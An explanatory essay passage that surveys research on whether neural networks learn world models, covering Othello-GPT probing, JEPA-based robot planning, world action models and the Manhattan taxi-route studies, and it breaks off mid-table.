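It isn't clear how much of this applies to present systems. A chatbot doesn't have access to the full state of the world it writes about, and that world changes. Nobody has shown that any such system performs nearly as well as possible on every goal in a broad class, and the guarantee is much weaker for an agent that fails badly on some of them. If δ is 0.999 in the example above, the bound is about 2, which is too large to help estimate a probability.

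Being able to recover the probabilities from an agent's choices does not show that the agent represents them internally. The theorem also applies to a gigantic table that lists the right action for every goal and state, since an observer could extract the probabilities from the actions it lists. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not call such a table a world model. Finding out whether a network uses an internal state to produce its outputs requires looking inside it.

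### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues (2023) did this in *Emergent World Representations*. They chose the board game Othello because its rules are simple but the legal moves depend on the whole position. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. A square's colour can flip many times in a game, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show who holds which squares.

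Researchers trained a small transformer, known as Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves such as "F5, D6, C3". The network received each square as a token, with no board, no rules, and no indication that the tokens formed a grid. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves, which contain no strategy to imitate. After training on the random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

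Memorising games couldn't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model after removing every game that began with one of the four. On games with that opening, it still made illegal predictions only about 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of that activity, did poorly. A slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when applied to an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

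In the most informative part, Li and colleagues picked a square, say one with a black disc, and adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe classified the disc as white. They left the list of moves unchanged and let the network finish its prediction. If the network used the board it represented, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a white disc there. Across 1,000 cases, they counted the moves that the predictions wrongly included or left out, judged by the edited board. There were about 2.7 errors per case without the edit and about 0.1 with it.

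Half of these edited boards could never occur in a real game, but the predictions still matched the edited position. The network was therefore computing legal moves from its representation of the board, not recalling positions from training.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. When linear probes were trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, they read the board almost perfectly. The network had to predict moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both if it is stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". But "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its weights every turn, and its weights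 are fixed. Using the new description, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner in the network's representation of the board just by adding a vector to the network's activity.

Othello-GPT shows that a model can learn a usable representation of the board through prediction, without being given one. But it learned from millions of complete and accurate records of a tiny world, and text about the real world is neither. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale of models proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT. A map of the solar system shows where things are, an orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) also shows how they move, and a simulator can be used to work out what would happen if the sun were heavier. Othello-GPT's representation resembles an orrery, since it changes with every move. Mitchell thought that language models that track who does what in a story might reach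 that level too, but knew of little evidence that they contain detailed causal simulators.

Othello-GPT also doesn't check its moves. It uses its internal representation of the board to propose a move, but nothing in the network then tests that move and rejects it if it fails.

### Learning "right" from examples of "left"

Language models trained on ordinary text are harder to study, because nobody has a record of the world that produced the text. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, used a world small enough to fit in a prompt, a grid of zeros with a single 1. They gave a model a few grids, each followed by a word for the 1's position, such as "left", and tested whether it could use a related word, such as "right", that the examples had not covered.

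A model might have seen similar grids in training, so the researchers also rotated the grids. If every grid turns by 90 degrees, "left" may end up at the top, but "right" is still opposite it. A model that had learned how directions relate could adapt from the examples, whereas one that relied on memorised pairs of words and positions would be misled.

A further control scrambled the assignment of words to positions. The examples still taught the model which word went with which place, but the places were no longer related to each other as the words are in English. If a model were only learning arbitrary labels, scrambling should make little difference.

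The largest GPT-3 model could often name directions it had not been shown, including in rotated worlds, but did considerably worse in scrambled ones. Smaller models struggled throughout. GPT-3 seems to have learned from text how directions relate to one another, and to have needed only a few examples to match those relations to the grid. This partially answers Harnad's dictionary problem, since a learner who already knows how the words relate may need very few connections to the world. However, Patel and Pavlick had to supply those connections, and the grid was itself made of text.

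### Instructions for languages that nobody speaks

A more recent test challenges the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns. This claim is often summarized as "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models in plain English and asked them to write in those languages, without giving any example of a correct answer. They designed the rules so that a correct answer would look very improbable compared with ordinary text.

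The models were GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on and off, OLMo-2 and Llama-3-70B. The Llama model was a base model, which had been through pretraining but not later training to follow instructions. Each answered each task 50 times.

In one group of tasks, the models wrote a story of about 20 sentences. The baseline prompt asked for ordinary English. A second prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English but still asked for an English story. A third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models merely repeat what is in the prompt, the second and third prompts should have similar effects. The table gives the median share of the stories' letter pairs that were on the list, excluding material such as the model's written reasoning.

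| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | New language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo-2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing the pairs had a small effect, and the instruction to use them had a very large one. For Llama, though, the difference between the second and third prompts could easily have been due to chance.

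Another group asked models to put an irrelevant extra verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside every main verb. When the group revised the instruction to say that the extra verb should also be unrelated in meaning to the main verb, every model chose less related verbs, although related verbs are much more likely to occur together in normal text.

The hardest tasks were translations with an answer key. In one, the tense endings changed places between the two languages, so copying an ending changed the meaning. For example, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second. All the models came closer to the key than random strings did. A harder version had about 17 constraints, and its correct answers, mostly digits and punctuation, shared no characters with the prompt. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with thinking had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had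 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen with thinking occasionally matched an answer key exactly, which is much stronger evidence than beating random strings.

Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. They couldn't search GPT-4o's training data, which is private. A copying error left one story prompt with two wordings instead of the planned three, though this is unlikely to explain differences as large as those in the table.

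These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only reproduce which words tend to occur together. They give less support to Sutskever's argument about prediction, because the base model, the closest of the five to a pure predictor, gave the weakest results. The model that did best on the hardest task had further training in step-by-step reasoning. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that such training may bring out abstractions that models had already formed by learning to predict, but they didn't look inside the models to check.

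Performance also fell sharply when familiar symbols took on new roles, much as GPT-4's did in Mystery Blocks World. Following a rule given in the prompt differs from tracking facts outside it, since a model could translate perfectly between two invented languages and still give the wrong birthday for a real person.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe can read the board from Othello-GPT much better than from the untrained copy given the same moves, so training made the board much easier to read. This partly answers an objection to treating the probe's success as evidence of a world model. A reader commenting on Mitchell's essay pointed out that any list of moves fixes the position, so a correlation between the network's activity and the board is to be expected.

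The network might still have organised the information without using it, as with the inert grids that Lepori and colleagues found in language models. The intervention rules this out for Othello-GPT, because changing the represented disc changed the predictions to fit the new board. An edit that merely disrupted the network might have made its predictions worse, but it would be very unlikely to produce the right legal moves for a position that can't occur in the game.

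This answer doesn't automatically carry over to other networks. Each claim that a language model uses a fact it represents needs to be tested with its own intervention, and the effect should be specific. For example, if researchers change a model's representation of where a character in a story is, its answers about her location should change but its answers about her age should not.

### Whether a world model amounts to understanding

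Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, accept that networks may have world models but deny that a world model is enough for human-like understanding. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, somebody places 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first. Chains of dominoes then try possible divisors. If any divisor works, the dominoes in a "divisor stretch" fall, and if none does, those in a "prime stretch" fall.

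A world model that tracks every domino would correctly predict that the divisor stretch stays standing. Its only explanation for why a particular domino there never falls would be that the neighbouring dominoes never fall either. The real explanation is that 641 is prime, and a list of standing and fallen dominoes doesn't include that fact.

Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about proofs. Checking a proof step by step can confirm that each step is valid, but understanding it also means seeing why the steps come in that order and which one contains the main idea. They cite Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that certain primes are sums of two squares. Many mathematicians can easily verify this proof but struggle to understand it. In physics, someone can picture electrons jumping between orbits without knowing that Niels Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at specific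 frequencies.

These examples do show systems that lack understanding, but the systems can still check answers. The domino tracker would get 641 right, and for 391 it would predict a signal in the divisor stretch. A system that can follow a proof and reject an invalid step is also doing what Sutton and Kambhampati think ordinary language models can't do reliably. The lack of understanding would probably matter more for proposing answers, since a system with no sense of why a proof works would have little to guide it towards the next proof.

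A defender could instead add "641 is prime" to the world model as part of the state. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if a state may contain anything, no failure could count against the claim that a system has a world model. The same problem arises in *From Tokens to States*, where the state was just the text so far. The Othello-GPT experiment avoids this problem because Li and colleagues specified the state before they edited it, and the edit could have failed to change the predicted moves.

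## The view that checking requires a model learned from sight and action

LeCun agrees with Sutskever that a network can learn how the world works by predicting, but he thinks text is the wrong thing to predict. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says language is easy because the number of possible words is finite, so a network can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and much of what a frame shows, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, can't be predicted from the frames before it.

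LeCun therefore wants networks to predict a description of the scene that leaves such details out. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position of each molecule. In his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns images into lists of numbers, and a predictor learns to predict the numbers for one part of a video from those for another. If the predictor also receives an action, it becomes a world model. LeCun said at Brown in April 2026 that a system can plan with such a model (Brown University, 2026). He has left Meta to build these systems at a new company, AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

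LeCun accepts that some checks don't require vision. He tells Manyika that developers can run programs and check proofs, and that some systems already have a language model write many candidates and a separate network choose among them. Dividing 391 by 17, for example, requires no sight or action. His view is more plausible for physical actions, where there is often no tool like a calculator to check the answer and a wrong move may have serious consequences.

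Even a model of what actions do can sometimes come from text. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, wrote the rules of a game in plain English and converted them into a simulator that tracks the state exactly. Agents trained in the simulator won about 79% of games, against 11% for language models that worked from the text. The agents had practice and an exact state, so this is a weak test of language models. Still, the simulator came from a written description. This was possible because the game had complete rules, which nobody has written for a setting such as a kitchen.

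### Planning by predicting the result

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a plate, and its goal is given as a photograph of the cup on the plate. The robot would plan with a learned model f as follows.

1. The encoder turns the camera's current image into a state s_t and the photograph into a goal state s_g.
2. The planner draws several hundred candidate sequences of actions at random.
3. For each sequence, the model predicts the next state, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next action, and so on to the end of the sequence.
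4. The planner measures how far each predicted end state is from s_g. It drops the sequences that end far away, draws new ones near the best, and repeats this several times.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence. The camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

This is generate-and-test, with the test in the fourth step. If the model predicts that a sequence will leave the cup beside the plate, the planner rejects it before the arm moves. Changing the photograph is enough to give the robot a different task. LeCun's lecture slides, published by French Tech Journal (2026), add safety guardrails to the search, so that a planner could also reject a route that would hit someone's hand.

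However, the planner tests predicted results, which may be wrong. Suppose the gripper has to move 10 cm and f overestimates every movement by a quarter. The planner rejects the correct command of 10 cm because f predicts that it would move the gripper 12.5 cm. It chooses 8 cm instead, and the next image shows the gripper 2 cm short. The planner then commands 1.6 cm, which leaves 0.4 cm. The gripper eventually reaches the target, even though f is as inaccurate as before, because each new plan starts from a real image.

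This doesn't help if the mistake can't be undone. If f predicts that the fingers will close around the cup's rim, but they knock the cup off the table, the next image shows the mistake too late to prevent it. Errors in the encoder are even harder to notice. If its numbers don't record whether the cup is full, a plan that spills the water and one that doesn't can be equally close to the goal, and encoding a new image won't reveal the difference either.

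Alaswad and colleagues point out that a world model's predictions can be consistent with its internal state even if that state is wrong, and that the error becomes detectable when a prediction differs from what happens. But in the procedure above, the new image replaces the predicted state. To check f, the system would also have to compare the image with the predicted state and respond to any difference, such as by trusting f less.

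### What robots have done with such models

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested this kind of planning on real robots. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the encoding of the missing parts. Then they froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. This training used no task labels or rewards, and it included failed attempts as well as successful ones.

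They used the resulting model on arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to the training data. When reaching for a point, the arm always got within 4 cm of it. For one such movement, the model predicted that a step only about half as long as the correct one would bring the arm closest to the goal. This was a real error much like the one in the example, and repeated looking made up for it.

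Each task had ten trials per laboratory. On average, the arm picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. The comparison system, Octo, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. Octo is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that maps camera images and an instruction or goal directly to movements without predicting their effects. When the task was just to grasp the box, the planner succeeded in only 25% of trials because the fingers had to open to the right width.

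But people had done part of the planning. For picking and placing, the robot received three photographs showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and finally in place. It switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Whoever took the first photograph had already worked out that the robot should grasp the object, and how. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

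A newer model needs less of this help. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot, and had them plan towards a single photograph of the end result. Larger models succeeded more often on a real robot arm. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

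*World Action Planner* (2026) tested whether a world model could predict success on a real robot after being fine-tuned on ten of that robot's failed attempts and no successful ones. The model correctly predicted what a successful placement would look like, so it was doing more than replaying those attempts.

Zholus and colleagues found that models with lower prediction error also planned better, and they recommend the error as a substitute for expensive robot tests. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a platform for testing world models, reports that prediction error correlated poorly with success for the two models it examined, and that failed attempts had much the same errors as successful ones. Both findings can be true, because Zholus and colleagues compared different models, whereas *stable-worldmodel* compared attempts by the same model. A better predictor can succeed more often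 on average even if its error on a particular attempt is a poor guide to whether that attempt will fail. The second finding is more relevant to checking, which concerns individual attempts.

*stable-worldmodel* also reports that small visual changes sharply reduced most models' planning success. The investor newsletter Silicon Sands News, whose author has a stake in a rival approach, reports in *Right Once Drift Wrong* that about half of one leading model's plans worked under normal conditions in a May 2026 benchmark. That fell to 12% when the agent changed colour and 6% when the background did. The encoder seems to make a large difference. In a simulated cube-moving task in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), a new background colour or camera angle lowered the success rate of one model, LeWM, to close to the 48% that random actions achieve. DINO-WM, which uses visual features from a pretrained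 network, stayed close to its normal performance.

The form of the representation also matters. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects and reached 86.1% in a robot-arm planning test, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its score to 58.3%, so the predictor caused many but not all of the failures.

### When training recovers the true state

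A planner that measures distances between encoded states depends on the encoder to keep those distances meaningful. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove when one version of JEPA training does this. They describe the true state of the world as a list of N numbers, z, such as the angles of a robot's joints. The encoder sees only an image of that state, and h(z) is its output. Training takes pairs of images from nearby moments, with true states z and z′, and minimises

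E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

which is the average squared change in the output. An encoder could make this zero by giving the same output for every image. To prevent such a collapse, the training also requires the outputs to follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction).

Klindt and colleagues first assume that the true state is Gaussian too and changes by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

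where η is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the state carries over. They prove that the loss can't fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and that it reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The encoder has then recovered the true state apart from the choice of axes.

The proof works because nonlinear features change faster. A feature proportional to a true variable has a correlation of ρ between one moment and the next. For a purely quadratic feature the correlation is ρ², and for a cubic one it is ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Training favours outputs that change little, so any nonlinearity in the encoding increases the loss.

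Rotation preserves distances, so a planner that looks for the shortest way to a goal makes the same choices with the encoded states as with the true ones. However, *DSReg* (2026), a follow-up, points out that each recovered number may still be a mixture of true variables, such as the cup's tilt and the lamp's brightness. A guardrail such as "keep the cup upright" concerns only tilt, so someone would have to use labelled examples to find which combination of numbers represents tilt.

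The guarantee is also narrow. Klindt and colleagues prove that among worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change with additive noise, it holds only for Gaussian ones. They tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian, a linear function of the encoder's output explained 95% of the variation in the true angles. On recordings of an agent pursuing goals, the figure never exceeded 50%, and plans made with that encoder were less direct. Goal-directed behaviour returns to the same few positions, so they recommend collecting data from something closer to random exploration.

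An encoder can still be useful without the guarantee. They also prove that small departures from the ideal training result cause only small errors in a Gaussian world, and V-JEPA 2, which uses a different training objective, moved real cups without it. A bigger gap for checking is that the theorem covers only the state, so the model still has to learn f, the effect of each action. An encoder also can't recover information missing from its input. A camera image may not show how heavy a cup is, just as a written description may not mention it.

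### Whether to predict the picture itself

Some of LeCun's opponents also want world models, but want them to generate what a camera would see. In *Critiques of World Models* (2025), Xing, Deng and colleagues say a world model should simulate all the possibilities an agent could act on. In their design, an agent proposes actions, the model simulates the results, and a critic scores them against the goal. This is close to LeCun's planner, but they would train the model on every kind of experience, including text, and build it partly from a language model. They would also use a generative loss, which compares predictions with actual observations.

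The risk of collapse, in which an encoder ignores its input, is a good reason to train a model to reproduce the camera's image. JEPA training needs a safeguard against collapse because it compares one network output with another. A model that has to reproduce the image can't succeed by ignoring it, but it may use much of its capacity on details such as leaves.

Xing and colleagues also define the model as a probability distribution over next states, p(s′ | s, a), whereas RoboJEPA predicts a single state. If a push is equally likely to slide a cup or tip it over, a single prediction may fall between the two outcomes, and the planner would then be scoring a result that never happens. LeCun handles uncertainty by leaving unpredictable details out of the description, but whether the cup tips over is both hard to predict and important.

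LeCun says predicting video frame by frame doesn't work that well. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble says some rival models predict pixels and geometry, while his company's models predict an abstract state. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with Nvidia's video generator Cosmos, using the same kind of planner for both. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. It never picked up and placed an object, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded with the cup in 80% of trials and with the box in 50%. Cosmos also got only a tenth as many candidates per round, so the comparison is stronger evidence that generating video is slow than that Cosmos lacks knowledge about physics.

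A video can look realistic without obeying physics. Silicon Sands News recounts that early critics of OpenAI's video generator Sora pointed to objects that morphed and liquids that behaved wrongly. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) say that developers still optimise general video models mainly for creative content and attractive images, and that these models often fail to follow instructions for manipulating objects. They gave several models 50 images of human hands and 50 of robots, each with an instruction, and had a GPT-based judge decide whether the resulting video followed it. The general-purpose model Wan2.1 succeeded in 32% of the hand videos and 4% of the robot videos. The largest version of Cosmos3, which its developers built with robots in mind, succeeded in 70% and 78% respectively.

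Guo and colleagues then trained Wan2.1 further on manipulation videos with detailed captions, which raised its scores to 80% and 90%. Human raters also compared the models' videos in pairs. These tests measure whether a video shows the requested task, but a video could do that and still violate physics, for example by showing a hand passing through a box. Acting on a video's prediction is a stricter test, because the action can fail on real objects if the prediction is wrong.

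### Policies that predict and act together

Many recent robot policies (the networks that choose a robot's actions) start from a video generator. Developers train them to predict future video together with the actions that would bring it about, and call them world action models, or WAMs. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, note that a WAM need not contain a separate world model when it runs. It also need not compare alternatives, which LeCun's planner does. Some WAMs generate future video every time they act, while others skip this step after training to save time.

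Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, compared the two designs using the same 5-billion-parameter video network, data and amount of training. The part that chooses actions could read tokens representing future frames in one version, but only the present in the other. The table shows the percentage of simulated tasks each version completed.

| Test | With future tokens | Without |
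|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| Changed camera, lighting, layout and so on | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| New tasks, no data | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| New tasks, known only from video | 69.90 | 5.90 |

On familiar tasks, the future tokens hardly matter, which explains why earlier researchers thought they could do without them. The largest difference is in the last row. Both policies had trained their video parts on recordings of the new tasks, without any record of the movements involved. Only the policy with access to the future tokens could use this training to act, probably because what the network had learned about the new tasks mainly affected how it processed those tokens.

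Zhou and colleagues tested whether the policy relies on the predicted video by stopping the prediction early. The video generator starts from random noise and refines it into clear frames, here in ten passes through the network. On one of the four groups of tasks, they let the video part of the trained policy run only once, when the future tokens were still pure noise. With this single pass, the policy already beat the one without future tokens by 8.2 to 89.8 percentage points across four tests. The remaining nine passes, which produce the actual video, added at most 1.8 points, and on one test the result was 1.62 points lower.

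When Zhou and colleagues trained versions with zeros in place of the noise, success on new tasks known from video fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. With learned placeholder tokens, it fell to 10.6%. They attribute the drops to the video network's original training, which used noisy frames but never zeros or placeholders.

Zhou and colleagues then built a policy, Simple-WAM, that always uses one pass over noise and is trained this way half the time. It completed 79.5% of the tasks with changed conditions and took 74.7 milliseconds to choose each group of actions, compared with 286.9 for the version that generates video. On a real two-armed robot, video of a new sorting task raised its success from 2.2% to 87.8%, compared with 68.9% for the policy that generated video and 10.0% for the one without future tokens. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a change in the scene can corrupt a generated video, whereas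 noise contains nothing to corrupt.

A policy that works this way never produces a finished prediction, so it can't inspect one. The pass over noise may still contain a rough forecast. In training, the network has to output the difference between the noise and the true future frames. When its input for the future is pure noise, the best output is the noise minus the average of all the futures that could follow from the present image. To get close to that output, the network has to capture something about what usually happens next, and the part that chooses actions can use this information without the network generating a clear frame.

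The policy uses a world model's information about the likely future to make a better first proposal. It doesn't check that proposal by predicting its outcome and discarding it if the outcome is bad. Success on new tasks is therefore no evidence that a robot tests its plans, even if its developers trained it to predict. The finding doesn't count against LeCun's planner, which does compare and reject candidates, but it shows that predictions can help a great deal without such comparison.

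A model can also be robust without reading future tokens. In the same tests, π0.5, a VLA with extensive earlier training on robot data, completed 84.4% of the tasks under changed conditions, more than Simple-WAM. It completed only 9.4% of the new tasks, and it had no way to learn from the videos of them. Zhou and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings would hold for larger models or for ones with that kind of robot training.

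Learning to predict during training can also have some benefit even when the policy no longer makes predictions. *PreWAM* (2026) compares a policy that learned to predict future states with one that didn't, and runs both without making predictions. The first policy's errors grew less when the images changed in brightness, contrast or colour. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) tested four ways of adding prediction to VLAs, and all four improved success on long tasks in randomised scenes, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. They helped little where the robot could mostly react to what it saw at that moment.

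### Checking the predicted video

Guo and colleagues' full robot policy, Video Prediction Policy 2, also produces its prediction in a single pass, after further training that condenses the usual many steps into one. It succeeded 58.5% of the time on ten kinds of task that a two-armed robot had not specifically trained for, compared with 40.0% for π0.5 after training on the same data. The GPT-based judge and the human raters compared videos with instructions only during the evaluation. When the robot runs, nothing checks the predicted video before the policy acts on it, so a bad prediction can lead directly to a bad movement.

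*EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks predicted videos during training. Its WAM receives the first image of a task it has never learned and generates a whole attempt, both video and actions, without moving a robot. Each attempt must then pass two checks.

- A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, describes the frames and judges whether the task is complete. It also looks for impossible changes in the objects or the robot. At least two of three judgements must accept the result.
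- An inverse dynamics model, a network that works out actions from video, reconstructs the movements that would produce what the video shows. The system discards the attempt if these differ too much from the actions the WAM proposed.

One attempt failed the first check because its video showed a blue duck going into the pink bowl. Another showed the ducks reaching the right bowls but failed the second check because the proposed actions didn't match the video. The WAM trains on the attempts that pass, generates new ones and repeats the process.

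After four rounds, a WAM based on Cosmos3 rose from 26.9% to 68.0% on seven new simulated tasks, while the same amount of ordinary training brought it only to 31.6%. The main test used the same scenes from which it had generated its practice attempts, so the result is weaker evidence about new scenes. A second WAM, DreamZero, rose from 28.5% to 46.4%, but on placing an empty cup it stayed at 25%, the same as with ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it generated too few useful attempts. Kambhampati's planner also generated too few useful attempts in Mystery Blocks World.

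These checks are outside the WAM and can reject its proposals, but they compare one network's output with the outputs of others. The networks' information about the world comes from the first image and from the recordings and pictures used to train them. If all of them were wrong in the same way about how slippery a bowl is, the video, the verdict and the reconstructed actions could agree, and the error would appear only when a robot dropped the bowl. On a real arm, successes rose from 6 to 23 out of 30 across three new tasks with ten trials each, so the attempts that passed the checks were accurate enough to learn from on those tasks.

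## Whether language models recover the structure behind their data and act on it

An internal check is only as good as the network's information about the situation. Othello-GPT recovered the board almost perfectly. Other networks predict nearly as well but recover much less of the structure behind their data, and a network that recovers the structure may still not act on it.

### A street map learned from taxi rides

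The best-known negative result comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained transformers on routes through Manhattan without giving them a map. The paper represented the streets as a graph of 4,580 intersections. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "N, NE, E". One transformer was trained on shortest routes and another on random walks.

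Both networks almost always predicted a legal next turn, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. But legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has recovered the structure behind its data. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs until all seven columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random without seeing the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

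They therefore tested longer continuations. When two routes with the same destination have reached the same intersection, the same continuations are legal after both, so a network that tracks the taxi's location should accept the same continuations for both. A perfect network would score 1 on this test. The random-walk network scored 0.50 and the shortest-path network 0.10.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes from the network trained on random walks. To fit all the routes, the map needed streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. Random errors alone didn't seem to explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes corrupted at the same error rate looked much more like Manhattan.

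According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), performance plummeted when the researchers "closed some streets and added detours". More exactly, they sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a different legal one, and the network then had to find a new route to the destination. When they replaced 1% of turns at random, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk network held up far better, and still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced 75% of turns.

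### A good map and a lost taxi

A map drawn from a network's mistakes can look wrong even if the network has learned the right streets, because the network may have lost track of the taxi's location. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found that it had learned the right streets but lost track of the taxi.

The network has a distinct pattern of internal activity for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could identify the taxi's position from these patterns at least 90% of the time on new rides. To test whether the network uses the patterns, they picked pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's pattern and added the other's. The network then chose the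 move that would be right from the other intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used the patterns of random intersections and 0% without an edit.

The network had also learned most of the streets. The researchers put in the pattern for an intersection and then gave the network a move. On 76.6% of streets, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection.

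However, the patterns overlap, because about 4,500 of them share a small part of the network's internal activity. If the pattern for the true position is weak, noise can make another pattern stronger, and the network may produce a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the true one. The true pattern weakened most sharply late in long rides that were still far from their destination. Such positions made up 5.4% of the test but 0.1% of the positions in the network's normal training data. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

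They explain the poor score on continuations the same way. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the network's activity identified the correct shared intersection, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The network made its errors later, when the continuation led it into an unfamiliar kind of ride.

The shortest-path network does have a poor map, since by the same standard the researchers could reliably read only 12.7% of its intersections. The main reason seems to be its training data, because shortest routes never show what happens after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues had found a similar difference in Othello. The Othello-GPT trained on random legal games did well on their tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly and broke down as soon as they forced it to make unusual moves.

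The network's design and training objective also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved results on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues compared two of these deeper networks, one of which had also learned to predict its own next internal state. A probe identified the next intersection from that network's activity for 94.8% of moves, compared with 81.9% for the other. This gives some support to LeCun's idea of predicting representations, although neither network took visual input.

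Losing track of the taxi's position can be as bad for checking as having a street missing from the map. If the network tested each proposed turn against its map before making it but had the wrong position, it would approve turns that are legal at that position but illegal where the taxi really is.

### Teaching a trained network something new

Vafa, Chang and colleagues later proposed, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), testing how a network learns instead of what it outputs or contains. Someone who understands a subject can usually generalise sensibly from a few examples. The researchers therefore fine-tune a trained network (train it a little further) on a small new task whose answers depend only on the state, then see how it answers for inputs it hasn't seen. They call the method an inductive bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is what it tends to assume when the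 examples leave the answer open. Unlike the probes described so far, this one doesn't read the network's internal activity.

One of their test worlds is a line of five positions. An object starts at position 1 and moves left, moves right or stays put, and the network learns to predict the moves. For each new task, the researchers randomly label every position 0 or 1, and the network has to give the label of the position where a list of moves ends.

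Suppose there are four lists of moves, two ending at position 2 and two at position 3. The two positions can be labeled in four ways, which gives four tasks. The table shows two imaginary networks' answers on these tasks, in order. One network tracks the position, and the other bases its answers on the last move.

| Moves | Position | Tracks position | Goes by last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
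| right, right, left | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| right, right | 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| right, right, right, left | 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

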